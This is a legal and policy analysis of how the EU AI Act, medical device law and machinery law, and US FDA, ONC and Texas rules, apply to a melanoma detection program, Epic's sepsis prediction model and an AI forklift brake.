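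A small difference in accuracy is unavoidable, and neither the Act nor the MDCG gives a numerical limit. The company sets its own thresholds, and Article 9 doesn't expressly require a separate one for each group. A company could therefore set a threshold of 85% for all patients together and pass with the figures above. An assessor could still object, with good grounds in the clinical evaluation, that 20 patients aren't enough to represent a group.

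The company can also narrow the intended purpose. Both laws require data suited to the intended patients, so a program labeled for light skin only would need few photographs of dark skin. Such a label is more honest than claiming to serve everyone, but it leaves other patients without the program. Hospitals may still use the program on those patients, which the company has to consider as foreseeable misuse.

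### The dermatologist's check

Under the MDR, the company has to reduce the risk of user errors, taking account of what users know and whether they need training. The AI Act goes further by requiring the company to design the program so that people can oversee it and to provide instructions that help them interpret its output. For example, a dermatologist who knows that the program was trained on few pictures of dark skin has a reason to check its output more carefully for patients with dark skin.

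More human control isn't always safer. The MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, whose software should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if that would endanger the patient. The melanoma program is easier in this respect because the dermatologist can disregard its result.

The harder problem is that the dermatologist may stop checking, as the safety operator did in Tempe. Neither the right to override the program nor a good manual prevents this. The company could measure it in the clinical evaluation by having dermatologists use the program and counting how many of its errors they correct. If they correct few, oversight is a weak safeguard, and the company shouldn't rely on it to justify the program's error rate.

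The MDCG's 2025 answer on training is out of date. It said the AI Act required manufacturers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual employee reaches a particular level.

### Changes after sale

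The company now wants to retrain the program on more photographs of dark skin. The company has to apply up to three different tests to the new version.

Device law has its own rules on which changes to a certified device need a new assessment. The AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which the MDCG describes as an independent concept of the Act. When the MDCG answered, the Commission still had to write guidelines on the term, and the two groups planned to work out afterwards how those guidelines apply to medical devices. Until then, the company could find that a change is major under one law and minor under the other.

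The MDCG gives one way to avoid this for programs that continue to learn in use. The company can describe planned changes in advance and have them assessed with the original program. These changes then count neither as a substantial modification under the AI Act nor as a change to the certified device under the MDR. In its answer, the MDCG doesn't explain how this works for a program that stays fixed in the hospital while the company retrains it in its own offices.

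Programs already on sale when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The MDCG read this exemption narrowly in 2025, because "placing on the market" in EU product law refers to each individual product, but the 2026 amendment extended it to later copies of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

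If retraining on more photographs of dark skin is a significant design change, the company would lose its exemption from the AI Act's requirements by making the program fairer, which gives it a reason to leave the program alone. Device law limits this incentive, because the company must keep monitoring the program and correct safety problems whatever the program's status under the AI Act. But that duty applies most clearly to dangerous errors, so a company could more easily postpone an improvement that is desirable but not urgent.

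Both laws also require monitoring after sale, and the company can keep one plan for both if the protection is equivalent. According to the MDCG, the AI Act's main addition is that the company must look for interactions with other AI systems where relevant. For example, a hospital might install software that brightens photographs before the melanoma program analyses them, and neither supplier would notice the effect by monitoring only its own product. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

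### Who reports which harm

The law firm Freshfields reports in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) that in September 2025 the Commission began consulting on draft guidance on serious incidents. Freshfields lists four outcomes that make an incident serious under the AI Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

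For medical devices, the AI Act requires a report only when fundamental rights law is breached, according to paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Harm to health is reported under device law, which has its own reporting system.

| What happened | Who reports | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| The program misses a melanoma and the patient suffers serious harm | The manufacturer | Device law |
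| The program works so much worse for one ethnic group that it leads to unlawful discrimination | The manufacturer | AI Act |
| Both at once | The manufacturer, twice | Both |
| A dermatologist corrects a verdict that could have led to serious harm | The manufacturer | Device law, which also covers incidents that might have caused serious harm |
| The program causes serious damage to property and harms nobody | Nobody | Neither |

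Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, welcomes the division because it prevents duplicate reports, and says all other incidents are reportable only under the sector's own law. That works well for injuries but not for property damage, the last row of the table, because the AI Act leaves it to a device law that is about health. This gap is minor for a program that reads photographs, but other medical devices could cause such damage.

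If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must inform the manufacturer immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. If it can't reach the manufacturer, the manufacturer's reporting duties pass to the hospital. The manufacturer then normally has up to 15 days to report the incident to the authority the country has designated, which passes the information on to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The manufacturer must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the program in a way that could obscure the cause. A manufacturer that discovers unequal accuracy should therefore notify them before it retrains the program.

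Recognising that there is something to report is difficult. One missed melanoma looks like an ordinary error, and the unequal accuracy appears only when somebody counts errors by group across many patients. Each hospital may have too few cases to see the pattern, and the manufacturer may not know which patients have dark skin. Even when the pattern is clear, the manufacturer has to decide whether it breaches fundamental rights law, which is a legal question more than a medical one. The breach might also be the hospital's, for using the program on people for whom it works badly. An injury to a patient, which device law covers, is much easier to recognise than a breach of non-discrimination law.

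Article 73 formally began to apply in August 2026, but no medical device is high-risk under the Act until August 2028, so there should be no Article 73 reports on medical devices before then. A program that keeps its exemption as an older product may never produce one. In that case, nobody would have to report discrimination by a program whose training data nobody had to check for bias under Article 10.

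### One set of documents, one assessment

Several provisions of the AI Act spare the company from doing the same work twice. Under Article 8(2), the company may include the tests, reports and documents the Act requires in those it already keeps under device law. According to the European Commission's *Article 8* page, this is the provider's choice, and the provider remains responsible for full compliance with both laws. Article 9(10) lets the company combine the risk management procedures, and Article 17(3) does the same for quality management. A company that sells medical devices already has a quality management system, so it can add procedures for data, record-keeping and human oversight instead of building another system.

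These provisions save paperwork but don't remove any requirements. The melanoma program can have a single technical file, but the file must still contain everything each law requires. How much this helps will depend partly on guidelines for combining the procedures without duplication, which the Commission must publish by 1 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

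Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the company follows the assessment procedure that device law prescribes. As part of that procedure, the notified body checks the device against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and assesses the quality management system that the Act requires. The company therefore doesn't need a separate AI certificate from another body.

In a single assessment, a notified body reviews the technical documentation of only a sample of devices, choosing representative ones from each category for Class IIa and from each generic group for Class IIb. The MDCG confirms that this sampling also applies to AI devices. If the company sells five Class IIa programs in one category, the notified body might examine the file of the one that detects fractures and certify all five without reading the file of the one that detects melanoma. Sampling makes sense when devices in a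 category have similar weaknesses. Two networks with the same architecture can have quite different weaknesses if they were trained on different images, so the case for sampling is weaker for AI programs than for two sizes of the same catheter.

### The notified bodies' 18 months

Notified bodies normally need a designation under both the AI Act and device law to assess AI systems. The 2026 amendment temporarily lets existing device bodies assess high-risk AI without the AI Act designation, provided that their earlier designation procedure covered certain of the Act's requirements on independence and competence. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would therefore end in late January 2028, about six months before the Act's requirements for high-risk AI begin to apply to medical devices.

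On this reading, the interim power exists only while no medical device has to meet the requirements. A manufacturer could use it to have a program assessed early, but the amendment doesn't say whether that assessment would still count in August 2028. A device body still waiting for its AI designation at that point could not assess the melanoma program.

Unlike the preamble, the binding text of Article 43(3) doesn't say that the bodies' power ends on 28 January 2028. It gives them the power and requires them to apply for designation by that date. A body that applied on the last day could argue that it keeps the power while the authorities consider its application. This is probably the better reading, because a preamble can help to interpret an EU law but can't add a limit that the articles don't contain. It would also avoid the absurd result of a body losing its power even though it applied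 on time. However, a new annex to the Act supports the opposite reading, because it states that only bodies designated under the Act may carry out these assessments. The Commission could settle the matter with one sentence of guidance, which manufacturers need well before 2028.

Even on the generous reading, the capacity of notified bodies is a problem. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, commented on the political agreement that preceded the amendment. It complained that legislators had let almost two years pass without enabling designations. It expected designation procedures to start perhaps in early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. If the procedures started in March 2027 and took a year, only five months would remain to assess the devices. Team-NB also expected the shortage of harmonised standards to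 complicate each assessment, and predicted bottlenecks as the deadline approached.

Team-NB's arithmetic is sound, though its members would benefit from simpler designation rules. The amendment addresses part of its complaint. If device law provides for it, a body can apply for designation under both laws with a single application and procedure. It also needs only one AI designation, however many product laws it works under. The exemption for products already on sale should also reduce the rush, because most existing programs won't need an AI assessment in August 2028. The shortage will most affect companies with a new or significantly changed program, including any that has just retrained its program to work better on dark skin.

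### The dispute over Section A

The European Commission was inconsistent about whether medical devices belong in Section A. Its proposal for the 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's direct application to them but kept it. In December 2025, its separate proposal to revise device law suggested moving them to Section B, alongside vehicles. The Council rejected Parliament's broader plan to move every Section A law, and the two reached a deal on 7 May 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the industry's trade association, expresses disappointment that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not.

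A month earlier, Olbrechts (2026), a director at MedTech Europe, had set out the industry's case in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A company that sells software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor its product after sale. In Olbrechts's view, a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work without making patients safer. Olbrechts argued that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so the specialists who assess the device should also assess the AI. Olbrechts proposed keeping the requirements on data, transparency and human oversight by writing them into the MDR.

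The weak point in the industry's case is that Article 43(3) of the AI Act already provides for a single procedure. Team-NB, whose members carry out the assessments, wrote that the format would remain integrated and that keeping devices in Section A made no difference to the requirements developers have to meet. Those requirements would otherwise have moved into the MDR. The industry's argument about side effects is stronger. Because devices stayed in Section A, notified bodies may need a new designation, and companies have to reconcile two definitions of a major change. The AI Act's obligations are stricter on training data and fundamental rights, so MedTech Europe went too far in claiming that they don't "raise the bar". The MDCG also found that the MDR doesn't explicitly address AI-specific risks.

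For doctors and patients, the strongest argument against the move is that it could have left a period without clear rules. Olbrechts conceded that this concern was legitimate, since hospitals already use these programs, but replied that the Commission could quickly write the requirements into the MDR with fixed dates. That could work, and legislators did set such a date for machinery, but it would have depended on the new rules arriving on time, and the AI Act's own standards were late.

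Section B would also matter to doctors and patients, because the AI Act's duties for deployers would no longer apply directly to hospitals, and neither would its rules on reporting fundamental rights breaches. Olbrechts wanted the MDR's Annex I to reflect the Act's rules on providers and deployers as well as its technical requirements. But Annex I sets requirements for devices, so it is an odd place to tell a hospital to monitor a program or alert its manufacturer. A move to Section B would have needed separate provisions for hospitals to keep the same protection.

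The compromise was the new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission adopt delegated acts that limit AI Act duties where product law protects people at least as well. These acts are due by 2 August 2027 and may not lower overall protection. They can limit the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 and most duties of providers and their business partners in Articles 17 to 25. They can't limit the hospital's duties as a deployer, the monitoring of devices after sale or the reporting of incidents.

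For the melanoma program, the best candidates are probably the health-related parts of risk and quality management, where the two laws overlap most. The rules on training data and bias are poor candidates because the MDR has no clear equivalent. If the Commission applies the test strictly, the company will avoid some documentation but still have to do most of the tasks that are new to it. Parliament and the Council will have three months to object to each act, and can extend that period by another three. An act that the Commission adopts on the last permitted day might not take effect until February 2028, when a company aiming for August would already have done most of the work.

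After the May deal, MedTech Europe asked legislators to use the revision of device law already under way to put the AI requirements into the MDR after all. If they agree, most of the Act's direct duties for medical devices could disappear before or soon after they take effect. A notified body may therefore have to apply for an AI designation in 2027 without knowing whether it will still need one for medical devices.

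## A sepsis prediction tool in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It is also hard to recognise as it develops, so hospitals have good reason to want software that gives early warnings.

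In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis prediction tool called the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record, and it alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had not reviewed it. In the EU, such a program would probably have needed assessment by a notified body.

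### The first version

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

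The study's counts come to the following rates.

| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 66 |
| Model raised an alert | 181 |
| Sepsis, with an alert | 22 |
| Sepsis, without an alert | 44 |
| Sepsis, with an alert, and no timely antibiotics from the doctors | 5 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and about 38 to find a sepsis patient whom doctors weren't already treating in time.

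Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the clinically useful one, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Epic's large dataset, of 405,000 patient encounters, did not correct this definition.

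A later test supports this explanation. The model did no better than chance when Michigan researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic's reply in 2021 concerned the choice of alert threshold. Hospitals can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they then miss more cases. The AUC of 0.63 summarises performance across all thresholds, so a different threshold would not have improved it.

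### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four large US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

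| | Version 1, 2021 study | Version 1, 2026 study | Version 2, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60%, by design | 60%, by design |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the fairest comparison is between the last two columns. Version 2 was better at every site and on every measure.

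In these figures, however, a warning counts as correct if it came at any time before the patient developed sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises studies that evaluate such models only patient by patient, because the models produce a new prediction every few minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted individual predictions instead and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

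The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Version 2 gave a usable warning for 60% of the other 70%, or 42% of all cases. Doctors probably already suspected an infection in many of the excluded patients, so the practical loss may be smaller than it looks.

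Performance varied between hospitals as well. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. The model did worse at the two sites that were purely specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and more of them develop sepsis late in their stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar weakness in version 1, which performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

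### When decision support counts as a medical device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, and in its March slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

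| To stay outside device law, the software must | How a sepsis alert fares under the FDA's reading |
|---|---|
| 1. Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | It depends on the data. Single test results are acceptable, but hourly heart rate readings form a pattern |
| 2. Analyse medical information, such as diagnoses and test results | It passes if it uses only such information |
| 3. Support a health professional or offer recommendations | It fails, because an alarm is a specific diagnostic output |
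| 4. Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | It fails, because there is too little time for a review |

The FDA's examples of devices include almost this exact case, software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington did not consider it a fundamental shift (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). For sepsis alerts, the main change is in the FDA's reasoning. The agency used to treat time pressure as a reason to fail criterion 3 and now considers it under criterion 4, although according to National Law Review, the old position remains in at least one passage of the guidance.

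The revision is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA won't enforce device law against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance that the FDA (2026) reissued in late January gives the example of a program that predicts heart disease and strokes. A long-term forecast from weight, smoking and blood pressure can qualify, but a forecast for the next 24 hours can't. A sepsis score that warns staff a few hours ahead clearly resembles the 24-hour forecast. Epic could present the score as a watchlist instead of an alarm, but this would probably not help, because the FDA also counts a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical.

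The guidance isn't binding. A software maker could point out that the four criteria in the statute don't mention urgency, and that criterion 4 covers only what the software is intended to let a professional do. The FDA answers that professionals need time to review the basis of a recommendation. This seems right for an emergency, but less obviously right for a warning that arrives seven hours early.

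### Does the clinician catch the error?

The exemption is based on the idea that a clinician makes the decision. An alert only prompts a doctor or nurse to examine the patient, and a false alarm may waste just a few minutes. Light regulation also lets companies replace a poor model quickly, and a long review might have kept hospitals on version 1 for longer.

This argument is reasonable for false alarms, at least while they are few enough for staff to take each one seriously, but it is much weaker for missed cases. When the model gives no alert, the clinician has no recommendation whose basis they could review. The FDA includes this problem in its account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because nothing prompted them.

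The sepsis studies partly support both sides. At Michigan in 2018 and 2019, doctors had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, so they were often ahead of it. In the 2026 study, version 2's correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, so clinicians evidently don't recognise every case as early as they could.

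Neither result shows how often clinicians rescue a patient whom the model has missed. The 2026 study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so its count of missed cases leaves out patients whose sepsis neither the model nor the staff ever detected.

An experiment on a different diagnosis is less reassuring. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI and about 11 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. They could disagree with the model but too often didn't, and explanations of its predictions did not significantly reduce the harm. These were online cases, without a patient to examine, so the effect may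 be larger or smaller on a ward.

### The rise and fall of the transparency rule

A second federal regulator, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review. ONC's conditions therefore affect almost every hospital through its software vendor.

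A rule known as HTI-1 added conditions for predictive tools. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it applied to developers of certified software, who could leave predictive tools out but had to describe any they included. The descriptions had to be in plain language and were meant to let users judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024.

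Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary, counts 31 items that vendors had to disclose, including a tool's intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks, but they did not have to test it at each hospital. Hospitals did not have to read the disclosures.

Such a description of the first Epic model might have helped only a careful reader. Epic's information sheet gave the favourable AUC. To see the problem, a hospital would have had to notice how Epic defined sepsis and understand why the definition mattered.

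In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary of the proposal, argues that the targeted certification criteria were well established in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. ONC wanted to drop 34 of its 60 criteria, but the final rule of October 2026 drops only 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removes the AI transparency requirements, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the descriptions, often called model cards, are no longer a condition of certification. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60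 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027.

ONC is partly right about duplication. To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that software come with a plain-language account of its purpose, data and validation, which is much of what ONC required. But the FDA's recommendation is for vendors who want to keep their software outside device law. A sepsis alert can't stay outside it, however good its description, because clinicians have to act on the alert quickly. If the FDA doesn't enforce device law against the alert, neither regulator makes the vendor explain it to hospitals.

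### State law

State laws can apply directly to clinicians and hospitals. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A patient who knows about a sepsis score can ask about it, but has little way to find out whether it works at that hospital.

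### One missed case

Suppose a Texas cancer hospital starts using version 2 in November 2026 and copies an alert threshold of 37 from another hospital. A patient on chemotherapy develops sepsis on her fifth day. Her score rises to 25, so no alert goes off. The night nurse, who has come to rely on the alerts, checks on her at the usual time, and the patient gets antibiotics six hours later than she could have. With Michigan's threshold of 14, the same score would have raised an alert.

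| Rules | Who has the duty | What the duty involves | Test on this hospital's patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Epic, as developer | Review before sale, if the FDA treats the alert as a device and enforces the law | No |
| ONC's transparency rule, still in force that month | Epic, as records vendor | Describe the tool and manage its risks | No |
| Texas law | Clinician and hospital | Review AI-created records and inform patients | No |
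| Hospital policy | Hospital | Whatever the hospital has decided | Only if the hospital chose to |

None of these laws required anyone to check whether 37 was a suitable threshold for this hospital's patients. Epic holds two of the roles in the table and knows the model best, but the hospital treats the patients and chose the threshold. The nurse had the least information, and the Texas duty to review AI-created records helps little when the AI has produced only a low number.

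FDA review might have exposed the weak definition of sepsis behind version 1. FDA review is less suited to version 2, because each hospital can tune the model, producing slightly different versions. All four sites in the 2026 study had tuned it, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how well it works untuned. They recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, but note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

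A local test isn't technically difficult. The hospital runs the model for some months without showing anyone the scores, then identifies the patients who developed sepsis and counts how many would have triggered an alert before doctors acted. It can then choose a threshold that keeps alerts to a number its staff can handle. The main obstacle is getting enough sepsis cases. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 10,000 patients to have 400 cases, enough to estimate the share the model would have flagged in time to within five percentage points. With 1,000 patients and 40 cases, the margin is about 15 points, so small hospitals would have to pool their data or accept a less precise estimate.

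In October 2026, provider groups asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The Epic model isn't generative, but the same argument would apply to its design and its definition of sepsis. It applies less well to the model's accuracy at a particular hospital, which Epic can't measure without that hospital's data.

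Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. A hospital that tunes a commercial model has developed only part of it, so Congress would have to decide whether the framework covers such models.

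For now, local testing depends on voluntary efforts. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the nonprofit ECRI is seeking US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

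## An AI emergency brake on a forklift under EU machinery law

Some forklifts carry an AI system that detects people in the truck's path and brakes if a collision seems imminent. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine such a system failing. A warehouse worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system doesn't recognise the person, and the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver brakes manually, just in time. The driver and the safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure.

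In 2026, the EU decided to move machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act applies directly, to Section B, where it applies almost only through laws specific to the product. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that this leaves AI safety functions in machines without equivalent rules until the Commission writes new ones.

### What machinery law already requires

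The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. One of the European Commission's concerns in revising the directive was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product goes on sale.

Annex III of the regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements for machines. Several of them affect the brake:

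- Neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control system's logic may lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings in a way that could be dangerous, even while it is learning.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions, where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need.
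- The truck must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space and remain correctable at all times. The control systems must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and these data must remain available for one year.

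Ståhl and Romani therefore go too far in claiming that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Their argument about records is stronger. The data kept for one year serve only to prove conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them. The authority can also ask for source code, which the regulation defines as software that humans can understand, but this explains little about a neural network because its behaviour depends on numerical weights learned in training.

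The manufacturer takes responsibility for the truck's compliance by signing a declaration of conformity, but doesn't necessarily have to fit an automatic brake. Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles, and sometimes must do both. For a forklift with a driver, the regulation requires adequate visibility from the driving position, with extra devices where direct vision is too poor. The brake assistant will be optional on many forklifts.

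### The move to Section B

The move took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU justified it by citing possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector.

The Commission must now adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

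| Matter | Machinery Regulation as it stands | AI Act duties that the delegated acts must reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No specific rules | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, checked for bias |
| Accuracy | No metrics, only a general duty to minimise risk | Tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance |
| Records | Data on safety-related decisions for one year, in self-evolving systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
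| Human oversight | A self-evolving machine must be correctable and explain its planned actions | A design that lets people understand the system's limits and intervene |
| Quality management | A full system only if the manufacturer chooses that assessment route | A full system in every case |
| Monitoring after sale | Sample tests and a register of complaints, if the risks call for them | A monitoring system based on a plan |
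| Incidents | Report a machine that presents a risk and doesn't conform | Report serious incidents |

The largest omission from machinery law is training data. If the manufacturer trained the brake's network mostly on pictures of upright workers in high-visibility vests, the network might miss a visitor in a dark jacket or somebody crouching to pick up a label. A careful risk assessment could reveal this, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't direct the manufacturer or an outside assessor to examine the dataset.

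The incident-reporting rules would help less than the table suggests. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to certain kinds of harm. Nobody was hurt in Ståhl and Romani's example, so the manufacturer probably wouldn't have to report it under either law. The monitoring duty is more useful, provided the warehouse tells the manufacturer about near misses.

### Does the move leave a gap?

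The AI Act's own requirements for AI in products also begin on 2 August 2028, so the maker of the brake would have had no high-risk duties before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move therefore takes no protection away from workers before that date. Workers have to wait a year longer than under the original Act because of the general postponement.

After that date, protection depends on whether the Commission adopts strong enough delegated acts on time. The requirements would have begun to apply automatically under Section A, even if standards and guidance were late, but under Section B they apply only if the Commission has written them into machinery law. The amendment obliges the Commission to do so but provides no fallback if the Commission misses the deadline.

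Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by two more. An act that the Commission adopts after the beginning of April 2028 could therefore miss the deadline. Even an act adopted in April would leave manufacturers only about four months to adapt their designs and, where necessary, obtain an outside assessment. They can start earlier from the AI Act's text, but they would be guessing which details the Commission will change.

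Ståhl and Romani wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had proposed amending the Machinery Regulation. No draft delegated act appears to have been public by early December. Their request for a clear timetable with milestones is reasonable, and such a timetable would help manufacturers as much as workers.

The amendment also leaves room for weaker rules. The delegated acts must reflect the "relevant" requirements and provide protection "consistent" with the AI Act. "Consistent" is a looser standard than the one for products in Section A, where the Commission may relax an AI Act duty only if the product law gives "equivalent or higher" protection. Still, a delegated act that left out training data altogether would surely fail the looser standard too.

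Another difficulty is that Annex III covers how machines are designed and built, while companies carry out monitoring and incident reporting after the sale. The Commission will have to fit duties for companies into a list of requirements for machines. Legislators clearly authorised this, but they didn't explain how a duty that arises in 2030 can be a condition for selling a forklift in 2028.

Some protection could disappear even if the acts arrive on time and follow the listed articles closely. The list omits the AI Act's duties for deployers, and the deployer here is the employer who runs the warehouse. Those duties would require the employer to monitor a high-risk system and to inform workers' representatives before using it at the workplace. The Machinery Regulation sets duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, and leaves rules on workers' safety during use to the member states.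 Workplace safety law still binds the employer, but a union might miss the right to be informed more than any technical requirement.

The two laws will also carry different penalties. Companies that breach the AI Act's high-risk duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to IBF Solutions, which sells product compliance software. Each country sets its own penalties for breaches of machinery law, and these may be lower.

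Machinery manufacturers could face stricter rules for existing models than other manufacturers, because the exemption for products already on sale covers the AI Act's requirements but not the new ones in machinery law. Unless the Commission writes an exemption for those too, every new forklift sold after the deadline would have to comply with them, even if the model has been on sale for years.

Like the unions, the European consumer organisation BEUC thinks the special treatment of machinery weakens protection, Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. A more cautious assessment seems fairer. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that legislators meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what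 the delegated acts contain.

### Using AI Act standards in the meantime

Until harmonised standards for AI exist under machinery law, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to conform to the requirements in Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems".

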